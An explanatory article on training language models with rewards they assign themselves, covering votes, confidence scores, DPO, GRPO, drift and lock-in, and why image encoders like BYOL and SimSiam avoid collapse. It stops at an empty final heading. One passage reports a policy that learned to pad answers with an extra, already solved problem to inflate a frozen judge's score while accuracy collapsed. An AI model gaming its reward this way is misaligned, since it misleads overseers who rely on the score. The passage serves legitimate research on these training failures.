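# Training a language model on its own judgments: drift, collapse and what prevents them

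## What does it mean to train a model on its own judgments?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text that people wrote. In a second phase, called post-training, the model answers prompts, something scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores usually come from people who compare answers, a separate reward model that imitates their comparisons, or a program that checks each answer against a key. In self-judged training, the model that writes the answers also scores them.

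Training a model on its own judgments is attractive partly because human ratings are expensive, and answer keys exist for mathematics and code but not for most of what people ask. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, also argue that a frozen reward model cannot improve during training, whereas a model that grades itself might get better at both answering and grading. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent by training it on the contest's questions without the answers. But He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that accuracy in runs of this kind tends to rise and then fall late in training, even as the reward the model gives itself keeps climbing.

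### One round of the loop

Take the prompt "What is 48 − 12 × 3?" The right answer is 12, because multiplication comes first. Working from left to right gives 108. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model answers the prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Suppose that eight samples give 12 five times, 108 twice and 84 once.
2. The judge, which is the same model or a recent copy of it, scores the eight answers. If the judge is a vote, each 12 gets a 1 and the other three answers get a 0.
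3. The training program turns the scores into a signal. This is either a number for each answer, measuring how far it beat the rest of the group, or a pair made of a better and a worse answer.
4. An optimizer changes the model's parameters slightly, so that 12 becomes likelier and 108 and 84 less likely.
5. The changed model answers the next prompts and, in most versions, judges those answers too.

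Nothing in these steps consults arithmetic. Had the model given 108 five times and 12 twice, the same code would have rewarded 108.

### Where the judgment comes from

The example uses the voting method of Zuo and colleagues. A program extracts the final answer from each response, takes the most frequent answer as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it. In their runs, the label comes from 64 responses, and 32 of those are used to update the model. The method only works when a program can extract and compare the answers, so it can't be used for essays or advice.

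Confidence needs no such comparison. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, score each response by its "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities were from an even spread, averaged over the response:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and KL measures the difference between two distributions. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens, a uniform distribution scores 0. Putting 70 percent on one token and 10 percent on each of the others scores 0.43, and putting 97 percent on one and 1 percent on each of the others scores 2.08. Because the score applies to the whole response, the five responses ending in 12 can get five different rewards, and a fluent derivation of 108 can get a higher reward than a halting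 derivation of 12.

A model can also grade its own responses against written criteria. Yuan and colleagues sample four responses to a prompt, then give the same model a grading prompt that awards up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They average three gradings of each response, pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and drop ties. This method works for any request, but it depends heavily on the grader's judgment, since none of the five criteria explicitly covers whether a calculation is correct.

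In constitutional training, people write principles and the model interprets them in each case. The model criticizes and rewrites a draft in light of a principle, or chooses which of two answers fits the principle better, and the developers train on the results. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the human contribution to one such line of work as weak supervision in the form of a text rubric.

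A stronger outside model can also act as judge. *JURY-RL* (2026) treats this as a separate category because it reduces the risk of a model confirming its own mistakes. Research on self-judgment is divided between problems with checkable answers and general-purpose self-grading. He and colleagues cover votes and confidence on problems with checkable answers and expressly exclude general-purpose self-grading. Much of the cleanest evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can use an answer key to see when training goes wrong, and applying that evidence to open-ended grading requires care.

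### Policy, reward and the price of moving

The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution: $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is the number that the judge attaches to that answer. Maximizing reward alone would put all the probability on the top-scoring answers, so many methods charge a price for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the model as it stood when this phase began:

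$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Training maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the trained policy's distance from the reference policy. The distance is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy puts probability where the reference had little.

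Suppose the reference gives 12 with probability 5/8, the reward is 1 for 12 and 0 for anything else, and $\beta$ is 1. Staying at the reference earns 0.625. Giving 12 every time earns 1 minus a penalty of 0.47, or 0.53, which is worse than not training at all. The best policy gives 12 with probability 82 percent and earns 0.73. It follows from the general solution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

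which multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

Rafailov and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping answers diverse and preventing collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Whether it does so depends on its coefficient, $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy in the example answers 12 more than 99.99 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues use 0.005 by default, though on a differently scaled reward, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, train with no KL term. The optimum also depends on the reference policy. If the developers make the 82 percent policy the new reference and train again with $\beta=1$, the optimum rises to 92 percent. If they keep the old reference, it stays at 82 percent however many rounds they run.

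*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues built on this solution, learns from pairs. Solving the equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels in any comparison. The training program then minimizes, averaged over all pairs,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

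where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Only the order of the two answers enters the formula. A judge that slightly prefers 108 to 12 and a judge that vastly prefers it produce the same training pair.

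*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), from Shao, Wang and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the scores themselves. Each response gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)},\qquad \text{update direction}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

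Responses above the group's average become likelier and responses below it less likely. The full algorithm also limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and its standard form subtracts the KL penalty. For the eight sampled answers the numbers are:

| Final answer | Times sampled | Majority-vote reward | Advantage of each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 |
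| 108 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 |
| 84 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses get the same reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If seven of the eight responses agree, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, about twice the penalty for each minority response in the table. This heavily penalizes a rare mistake when the rewards come from an answer key, but when they come from a vote, it heavily penalizes disagreement, even if the minority response is right. Once all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing more to the reward signal.

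### A constant reward and a constant judge

A reward that the model produces can depend on the very parameters that training changes. Gradient ascent then has two ways to raise it:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

The term with the logarithm makes the model produce high-scoring answers more often. The other term changes the scoring so that the same answers get higher marks. Standard post-training sets this second term to zero because it assumes the reward comes from outside the model. *REAL* (2026), a method for training language models as graders, keeps both terms.

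*Stop-gradient* deletes the scoring term. The program computes the reward from the current model, then treats it as a constant when computing the update. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this. It favors responses on which the model's own training gradient would be small, and it detaches that measurement before updating. Majority votes and grades that the model writes out as text have no scoring term to delete, because they have no gradient for the optimizer to follow.

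Stop-gradient holds the judge fixed for only one update, though people often confuse it with freezing the judge. At the next update the changed model does the scoring, so the standard can move over time even though no gradient passes through it. A frozen judge is a copy whose parameters stay fixed for the whole run, or a file of labels that the developers computed before the run. Other settings fall between these two. The vote used by Zuo and colleagues changes as the policy changes. Yuan and colleagues keep one judge for a whole round (3,964 pairs in the first round) and then replace it with the newly trained model. An *EMA teacher*, a copy whose weights are a running average of the trained model's weights, changes more slowly than that model.

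Experiments confirm that the two kinds of constancy are separate. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model with self-certainty scores, taken in one run from a fixed copy of the starting model and in the other from the current model. Both runs treated the reward as a constant in the update. With the fixed judge, the policy began adding an extra, already solved problem to its answers around update 100, which inflated its score while accuracy collapsed. With the current model as judge, training stayed stable. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the opposite for labels chosen by vote. Labels from the fixed starting model kept training stable, while labels from the changing policy contributed to instability. The results probably differ because the experiments froze different things. A stored label is a single answer, and padding a response does not bring it closer to that answer.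 A frozen scorer can score any text, so the policy can learn to write text that the scorer overrates.

### Mode collapse, drift and lock-in

In *mode collapse*, the policy puts almost all its probability on one answer or one style of answer. Suppose that after training the model answers the arithmetic prompt a thousand times with the same sentence, ending in 12. The answer is right and the judge's standard has not changed, so there is no drift. If a higher sampling temperature restores other wordings, and the judge scores them as highly as before, nothing has locked in either. The same narrowing is harmful when it affects stories, or hard problems that need a second approach. Collapse can also be total. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for low entropy, meaning little spread in its next-token probabilities, it ended up producing the same character whatever the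 prompt.

*Drift* is a change in the judge away from the standard the developers originally intended. For example, suppose the rubric asks for correct and clear answers. In round 1, the model gives five points to a correct two-line answer and two points to a polite, page-long answer that is wrong. By round 6, the updated model reverses those marks under the same rubric. Drift differs from collapse because the model may still produce a wide range of answers, and from lock-in because a few hundred human-graded examples may be enough to restore the original marks. The reward curve cannot reveal drift because the drifting judge assigns the rewards. To detect it, developers have to keep a set of answers with their original marks and have each new judge mark them again.

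*Value lock-in* means that repeated training has entrenched a preference so deeply that later rounds no longer correct it. The preference need not be bad. For example, developers might want answers about medicines to refer the reader to a doctor, and the model might learn to prefer such answers. Twenty rounds later, the developers rewrite the rubric to allow direct advice, but the model still marks it down when judging answers. The model's judgments have not drifted from the developers' original standard, and its answers have not collapsed, since they still vary in content and style.

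Lock-in can also work through the samples. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer earns the majority reward and gains vote share each round. Suppose the right answer is 12, but 108 is the most common answer at first, and training cuts the chance of sampling a 12 to one in a thousand. Fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight samples will then contain a 12. Replacing the vote with an answer key at that point helps very little, because there is hardly ever a right answer to reward. Collapse and lock-in occur together here, although the judge's rule of rewarding the majority has not changed since the first round.

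### Why image encoders are a useful comparison

Other networks learned from targets of their own making before language models did. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its representation. In one family of methods, researchers alter a photograph in two ways and train the encoder so that the representation of one version predicts that of the other. An encoder could do this perfectly by giving every picture the same representation, a failure known as *representation collapse*. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed that such solutions exist and that their network fell into one when they removed stop-gradient. Researchers can retrain encoders with one part missing at a time and work out the mathematics of simplified versions, so why encoders avoid collapse is far better understood than anything comparable for language models. Zhang,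 Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, have already borrowed one remedy from image methods, a slowly moving teacher. The comparison is weakest on truth, because an encoder's target can be uninformative but not false in the way that 108 is.

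## Why do image encoders that learn from their own outputs not collapse?

Most of the evidence comes from two methods, BYOL and SimSiam. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, and Chen and He simplified it into SimSiam later that year. Neither method uses labels or compares two different photographs, so in theory both should collapse.

### Two views of one photograph

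Suppose the training program picks a photograph of a dog. One step then goes like this:

1. The program alters the photograph twice at random, by cropping, flipping, blurring and changing the colors. This gives two *views*, $x_1$ and $x_2$.
2. The encoder $f$ turns the first view into a list of numbers, $z_1=f(x_1)$.
3. The predictor $h$ turns $z_1$ into a guess at the representation of the other view.
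4. The target branch turns the second view into $z_2$. In SimSiam the target branch is the encoder itself, and in BYOL it is an EMA teacher.
5. The optimizer changes the encoder and the predictor so that the guess and the target point in more nearly the same direction. It treats the target as a constant.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{h(z_1)}{\|h(z_1)\|}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{sg}[z_2]}{\|\mathrm{sg}[z_2]\|}$$

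where sg marks the stop-gradient. It reaches its minimum, −1, when the guess and the target point the same way. Both methods then swap the two views and add a second loss of the same form. BYOL's teacher has weights $\xi$ that follow the encoder's weights $\theta$ by the rule $\xi\leftarrow m\xi+(1-m)\theta$, with $m$ just below 1. After training, the researchers throw away everything except the encoder.

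To predict one crop of the dog from another, the encoder has to record something the two crops share, such as the coat. A collapsed encoder instead gives every picture the same vector $c$. The predictor maps $c$ to $c$, so the loss is −1 for every pair of views, even though the encoder's output is the same for a dog and a bridge.

Researchers measure the damage with a test called linear evaluation. They freeze the encoder, train a simple classifier on its representations of labeled pictures, and count how often the classifier picks the right one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Random guessing scores 0.1 percent.

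### What happens when a part is missing

| Change | Accuracy with the change | Accuracy without it | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam without stop-gradient | 0.1% | 67.7% | Chen and He |
| SimSiam without the predictor | 0.1% | 67.7% | Chen and He |
| SimSiam with the predictor frozen at random weights | 1.5% | 67.7% | Chen and He |
| BYOL without the predictor | 0.2% | 72.5% | Grill and colleagues |
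| BYOL with the current encoder as target | 0.3% | 72.5% | Grill and colleagues |
| The same, with a faster predictor | 66.5% | 72.5% | Grill and colleagues |
| BYOL with a fixed random network as target | 18.8% | 72.5% | Grill and colleagues |

The two methods' scores are not directly comparable, because the SimSiam runs lasted 100 passes through the data and the BYOL runs 300.

A score of 0.1 percent doesn't by itself prove collapse, since a network whose training diverges also scores at chance. Chen and He therefore measured how much the outputs varied from picture to picture. Without stop-gradient, the network collapsed, with the loss quickly falling to −1 and the variation falling to zero. With stop-gradient, the outputs were about as spread out as vectors pointing in random directions. When the predictor was frozen, training failed without collapse. The loss stayed high, so the network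 had not found the constant solution or any other. The predictor has to keep learning as the encoder changes.

Stop-gradient does not prevent collapse without a predictor, at least in the two-way version of the loss. Each half of that loss blocks the gradient through one of the two views, but the other half supplies it. The total gradient is half as large as it would be without stop-gradient but points in the same direction, so the encoder still collapses.

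Some researchers suspected early on that batch normalization prevents collapse. This common layer rescales activations using statistics from the whole batch, so one picture's output depends on the others. When Chen and He removed it from the layers after the main network, accuracy fell to 34.6 percent, but the encoder did not collapse. Without stop-gradient, the encoder collapsed even with every normalization layer in place.

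An encoder can do without an EMA teacher if its predictor learns fast enough. SimSiam never had one, and although removing the teacher ruined BYOL, Grill and colleagues got most of the accuracy back by raising the predictor's learning rate. The teacher's speed still affects quality. Accuracy was 68.4 percent with $m=0.9$, 72.5 percent with $m=0.99$ and 69.8 percent with $m=0.999$. A teacher that never moves prevents collapse, but the encoder learns little from it. Such a teacher is a random network whose own representations score 1.4 percent, and an encoder trained to predict them reaches 18.8 percent. That improvement gave Grill and colleagues the idea for BYOL, which is to use the better representation as the next target.

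The predictor's position also matters. In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept all of SimSiam's parts but reversed the flow of the gradient, so that the encoder learned only through the branch without a predictor. Accuracy fell from 66.62 percent to 1 percent, which is chance for the 100 classes in their test. Putting a predictor on both branches also gave 1 percent. Asymmetry between the branches is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, because the encoder has to learn through the predictor, from a target that has not passed through it.

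### Early explanations

Grill and colleagues argued that discarding information makes the encoder's predictions worse as long as the target is fixed. Suppose there are only two photographs, and the teacher represents them as +1 and −1. If the encoder gives them different numbers, a good predictor gets both right and the error is 0. If the encoder gives both the same number, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1. An optimizer that could also change the target would remove this error by shrinking +1 and −1 to 0, but stop-gradient prevents that.

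The argument assumes that the predictor is always close to optimal, and Grill and colleagues presented its conclusion as a hypothesis. Later evidence suggests that a near-optimal predictor is not the full explanation. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) computed the best linear predictor directly and inserted it during training. On STL-10, a smaller set of photographs, this gave an accuracy of 32 to 41 percent, compared with 74 to 75 percent for a linear predictor trained in the ordinary way.

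Chen and He compared SimSiam to k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centers. In their account, SimSiam alternates between fixing a target for each picture and fitting the encoder to those targets. They tested this by storing the targets and reusing them. Reusing them for 10 or 100 updates worked slightly better than refreshing them at every update, and reusing them for a whole pass through the data also worked. This supports their account, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't explain why the alternation avoids the constant solution.

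They also suggested that the predictor estimates a picture's average representation over all possible alterations. To support this, they removed the predictor, used a running average of each picture's past representations as its target, and reached 55.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by averaging 10 or 25 fresh views of each picture. The encoder collapsed both times, although the running average worked in their setup. Averaging over views therefore does not prevent collapse. The running average probably helped because its targets came partly from older versions of the encoder.

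### A model with one weight per network

Tian and colleagues simplified the problem enough to solve it. They made every network linear and assumed three things: the teacher's weights are always proportional to the encoder's, the data and the alterations vary equally in all directions, and the predictor is symmetric, meaning that feature A counts as much in predicting feature B as B does in predicting A. The system then splits into separate copies of a problem in which each network is a single number.

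In this small problem, a picture is a number with an average square of 1, and each view adds its own random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The encoder multiplies its input by $w$, the predictor multiplies the result by $p$, and the teacher multiplies its input by $\tau w$. So $\tau$ is the size of the teacher's weight relative to the encoder's. It is 1 when the teacher has caught up, and less than 1 while the encoder is growing and the teacher lags behind. Writing $c$ for the teacher's weight, half the average squared error is

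$$J=\tfrac12\big[(1+\sigma^2)p^2w^2-2pwc+(1+\sigma^2)c^2\big]$$

Stop-gradient means differentiating with $c$ held constant and only then putting in $c=\tau w$. Moving downhill gives the rates of change

$$w'=pw\big[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p\big]-\eta w,\qquad p'=\alpha w^2\big[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p\big]-\eta p$$

Here $\eta$ is *weight decay*, which most training programs use to pull every weight steadily toward zero, and $\alpha$ is how fast the predictor learns relative to the encoder.

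These equations already account for the ablations. Take stop-gradient away, with $\tau=1$, and the encoder's equation becomes

$$w'=-w\big[(1-p)^2+\sigma^2(1+p^2)\big]-\eta w$$

The bracket is positive whenever there is any noise, so the encoder's weight shrinks regardless of the predictor. With $\sigma^2=1$ the bracket is at least 1.5, so the weight loses more than three quarters of its size in each unit of time.

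With stop-gradient restored and the predictor removed ($p$ fixed at 1), the equation becomes $w'=-(\sigma^2+\eta)w$, and the encoder shrinks again. This happens because the best guess at a noisy target from a noisy view is smaller than the target. Without a predictor, the network can make its guess smaller only by shrinking the encoder, which also shrinks the next target. A predictor can make the guess smaller without changing the encoder, by settling near $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, or one half in this example. The reversed network of Zhang and colleagues, in which the encoder learns only through the target branch, fails in the model too. Its equation before weight decay is $w'=-w[(1+\sigma^2)-p]$, so the encoder shrinks for any sensible predictor.

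One more step reduces the two equations to one. The difference $w^2-p^2/\alpha$ shrinks at the rate $2\eta$, so after a while $w^2$ is practically equal to $p^2/\alpha$. Putting that into the predictor's equation gives

$$p'=p^2\big[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p\big]-\eta p$$

The predictor and the encoder now rise and fall together, and $p=0$ means a collapsed encoder. The weight stops changing at three values:

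$$p=0,\qquad p_\pm=\frac{\tau}{2k}\left(1\pm\sqrt{1-\frac{4k\eta}{\tau^2}}\right),\qquad k=1+\sigma^2$$

Zero is stable. Close to it, the growth term is proportional to $p^2$ and the decay term to $p$, so decay wins. The upper value, $p_+$, is stable as well and is the healthy state. The lower value, $p_-$, is a threshold: a weight that starts below it falls to zero, and one that starts above it moves to $p_+$. With $\sigma^2=1$, the numbers are:

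| Teacher ratio $\tau$ | Weight decay $\eta$ | Threshold $p_-$ | Healthy state $p_+$ | A start at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.444 | grows |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.138 | 0.362 | grows |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | collapses |
| 1 | 0.13 | none | none | collapses |

The second and third rows show how narrow the margin is. At $p=0.15$ and $\tau=1$, growth is $0.0225\times0.7=0.01575$ and decay is 0.015, so the weight grows slowly. At $\tau=0.9$, growth falls to 0.0135, so the weight shrinks. The threshold and the healthy state meet when $\eta=\tau^2/(4(1+\sigma^2))$, which is 0.125 for $\tau=1$. Above that value of $\eta$, the weight collapses from every starting point.

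Weight decay is useful despite its risk. Without it, the difference $w^2-p^2/\alpha$ never changes, so the strength of each feature depends partly on its starting value. On STL-10, the accuracy of BYOL with a linear predictor fell from 74.51 to 70.62 percent when Tian and colleagues turned weight decay off.

In the full linear model, each direction of the representation has its own copy of the equation and its own starting value, so some directions can shrink to zero while others persist. When Tian and colleagues trained BYOL on STL-10, some directions of variation grew and others shrank toward zero. So an encoder that passes an accuracy test may still have lost its weaker features.

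### The speed of the predictor and the teacher

A predictor that learns faster than the encoder helps prevent collapse. Without weight decay, $w^2-p^2/\alpha$ stays constant, and with $\sigma^2=\tau=1$ the predictor moves toward 0.5. Suppose the predictor starts too large, at $p=0.8$, and $w^2=0.1$. If both networks learn at the same speed ($\alpha=1$), $w^2$ would have to fall by $0.64-0.25=0.39$ for the predictor to reach 0.5. Since $w^2$ starts at only 0.1, the encoder reaches zero first. If the predictor learns ten times faster ($\alpha=10$), $w^2$ falls by only 0.039 and the encoder does not collapse.

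When the weights start small, a faster predictor holds back the encoder's learning. Starting from $p=0.1$ and $w^2=0.05$, $w^2$ grows to 0.29 if the predictor and encoder learn at the same speed, but only to 0.052 if the predictor learns a hundred times faster. The faster predictor has adapted to a nearly untrained encoder, and that encoder is all that remains when researchers discard the predictor at the end. Tian and colleagues use this to explain why inserting the best predictor directly worked so badly.

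A slow teacher also works in both directions. Its benefit is invisible in a single copy of the equation, because it concerns how the copies come apart in the first place. The predictor has to line up with the directions in which the encoder's outputs vary. Tian and colleagues proved that the two do line up, and stay aligned, if growth is slow enough. For a weight to grow while staying aligned, the model needs

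$$0<p\big[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p\big]-\eta<\tfrac12\big[(1+\sigma^2)p^2+\eta\big]$$

With $p=0.1$, $\sigma^2=1$, a weak decay of 0.01 and no lag ($\tau=1$), the middle term is 0.07 and the limit is 0.015, so the weight grows too fast. If the teacher lags enough to bring $\tau$ down to 0.4, the middle term is 0.01 and both conditions hold. But the lag also raises the collapse threshold from 0.010 to 0.029, so more of the weak features are lost, and it lowers the healthy state from 0.49 to 0.17. The healthy state rises again once the encoder's growth slows and the teacher catches up. Tian and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum, which takes very long if the teacher is very slow.

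They tested this account by forcing the predictor to be symmetric, as their equations assume. On STL-10, BYOL with a symmetric linear predictor reached 75.09 percent with an EMA teacher and 36.62 percent without one. With an ordinary linear predictor, it reached 74.51 and 72.85 percent. On ImageNet without an EMA teacher, it scored 0.1 percent with the symmetric predictor and 68.1 percent with the ordinary one. The symmetric predictor therefore needed the EMA teacher, while removing the teacher lowered the ordinary predictor's STL-10 score by less than two points.

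Two changes suggested by the model rescued the symmetric predictor without a slow teacher. Making the predictor learn faster helped, and so did applying weight decay to the predictor alone, which brought accuracy on STL-10 to 71.12 percent. Tian and colleagues then stopped training the predictor and calculated its weights with a formula from the model, based on the directions and strengths of variation in the encoder's outputs. On ImageNet this reached 72.4 percent, compared with 69.9 for a trained linear predictor and 72.5 for BYOL's usual two-layer one. This is strong support for a theory built on single weights, because its formula produced a working part of a deep network.

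### What survives without the simplifying assumptions

*Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves several of these results without the assumptions of Tian and colleagues, some of which are hard to verify in practice. It also settles the BYOL paper's conjecture that the method doesn't minimize anything.

Ordinary training follows the gradient of a fixed loss function downhill. Ponce and colleagues proved that stop-gradient and EMA updates do not, in general, follow the gradient of any smooth function. Their proof assumes a squared error and smooth networks with a linear last layer, but the networks can otherwise be deep and nonlinear.

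The one-weight model illustrates the proof. If a surface existed, the order of differentiation wouldn't matter, so the effect of $p$ on the update of $w$ would have to equal the effect of $w$ on the update of $p$. With $\alpha=\tau=1$, the first is $w[1-2(1+\sigma^2)p]$ and the second is $w[2-2(1+\sigma^2)p]$. They differ by $w$, so they agree only when the encoder is already at zero.

So training need not converge to the constant solution, even though that solution minimizes the original loss. But the usual guarantee that training makes progress and eventually settles is also lost, and a falling loss no longer shows that training is going well.

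For linear networks, Ponce and colleagues proved two further results:

- Without stop-gradient or an EMA teacher, gradient descent on the original loss always drives the encoder to zero.
- With either of them, the resting points at which the encoder has not collapsed are in general stable, so a run that starts close enough to one will settle there.

They also showed that such resting points generally exist when weight decay is small enough. For the case where each picture is a single number, they found a formula for how far the resting points are from zero. With the values from the worked example, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the formula again gives 0.138 for the unstable resting point and 0.362 for the stable one.

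But they couldn't prove that training settles in a healthy state from any starting point, and their simulations show that it sometimes doesn't. In 10,000 random trials with single-number inputs, 92.8 percent of the EMA runs and 82.0 percent of the stop-gradient runs reached the healthy state, and the rest went to zero. Both methods can avoid collapse in this setting, but the slow teacher used in EMA does so more often.

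Their experiments with real data are less reassuring. They trained video encoders with stop-gradient and with an EMA teacher for 300,000 updates, using code from V-JEPA, a video model trained with an EMA teacher. They then tested the encoders on recognizing actions. The weights showed no sign of converging, but the learning rate was constant, so random variation between batches would have kept them moving to some extent. Accuracy rose at first under both methods, then leveled off in the EMA run and declined late in the stop-gradient run. Random variation is a less convincing explanation for that decline, which would not have appeared in a shorter run.

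### Fast improvement, then slow collapse

*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) offers a mechanism for declines of this kind. An ordinary classifier has fixed labels, so its targets can't collapse. The paper instead studies a classifier in which each label has a vector that moves during training, and the loss pulls each picture's vector and its label's vector toward each other. As in SimSiam, all the vectors could converge to a single point, which would make the loss zero.

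Yao and colleagues' simplest model has no network, and the vectors move freely. If every picture clearly belongs to one class, each class gathers around its own point and stays there, so nothing collapses. The paper attributes collapse to *frustrated* samples, a fraction $r$ of the pictures that no arrangement can fit consistently, because of wrong labels, bad images or a network that is too weak. In the model, all the labels pull on these samples at once.

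If two labels start at +1 and −1 and 5 percent of the samples are frustrated, those samples settle at 0, halfway between the labels. The label at +1 then gets 95 percent of its pull from samples at +1 and 5 percent from samples at 0, so it moves to 0.95. Its own samples follow it there, and the next round takes it to about 0.90. The other label moves in from −1 in the same way, and the two stop moving only where they meet.

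This takes a long time when $r$ is small. If the model fits ordinary samples at a rate $\gamma$, the gap between the classes closes at a rate of about $\gamma r$, which is twenty times slower in the example. Accuracy rises quickly as the model fits the samples, then falls slowly as the gap closes. Yao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained real networks with movable labels on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Accuracy on the training pictures rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept falling. Language models trained on their own votes can show a similar rise and fall in accuracy, but the cause may be different.

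Yao and colleagues then added a linear layer that acts as the predictor, both from pictures to labels and from labels to pictures. They proved that without stop-gradient, total collapse remains the only resting point for any $r$ above zero. With stop-gradient, other resting points appear. At these points, the classes still merge along some directions but can stay apart along others, where applying the layer twice multiplies a vector by exactly $1-r$. That factor matches the shrinking effect of the frustrated samples. The layer therefore does the shrinking that would otherwise happen to the labels, much as the predictor does in Tian and colleagues' model.

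On MNIST, stop-gradient kept accuracy high and the labels apart for the 200 passes of the experiment. Yao and colleagues warn that the randomness of ordinary training can still occasionally cause an individual run to collapse, especially a long one.

Yao and colleagues' finding that clean data don't cause collapse is compatible with the proof that linear encoders without stop-gradient always collapse, as the one-weight model shows. With no noise and no weight decay, the shrinkage without stop-gradient is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, so it stops once the predictor $p$ reaches 1. In the models of both Tian and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, disagreement that no solution can remove drives the collapse. Tian and colleagues' model has this disagreement between two noisy views of one picture, and Yao and colleagues' model has it between the labels given to the same sample.

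### Writing the remedy into the loss

Other methods prevent collapse by changing the loss so that a constant output scores badly. Contrastive methods push the representations of different photographs apart. In Grill and colleagues' experiments, the contrastive method SimCLR scored 69.4 percent without a predictor or an EMA teacher. VICReg penalizes outputs whose spread falls below a fixed level. Some clustering methods require each batch to divide evenly among the clusters, which is impossible when every output is the same.

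These remedies may have more in common with SimSiam than their formulas suggest. In *The Common Stability Mechanism Behind Most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches*, Jha, Blaschko and colleagues (2024) split each representation into the average over all pictures and a remainder that distinguishes one picture from another. Because each representation is a vector of fixed length, a larger common part leaves less room for the remainder. Pulling two views together enlarges the common part a little at every step. Jha and colleagues argue that each successful method keeps the common part small in its own way.

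Zhang and colleagues had found experimental support for this in SimSiam. They isolated the extra push that the predictor adds to the gradient and found that it opposes the common part, but reinforces it in their reversed network. When they kept only the piece of the push that acts on the common part, accuracy was 48.08 percent. With only the other piece, which makes the features less redundant, accuracy was 66.15 percent, close to the 66.62 percent reached with both. With neither, the encoder collapsed. Even a predictor that only adds one learned vector to every representation prevented collapse and reached 49.82 percent.

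So opposing the common part is enough to avoid total collapse, but most of the accuracy comes from keeping the features different from one another. Jha and colleagues' derivation is weaker for SimSiam, because they assume that the predictor is almost perfect and that small changes in the encoder barely affect it.

### How far the proofs reach

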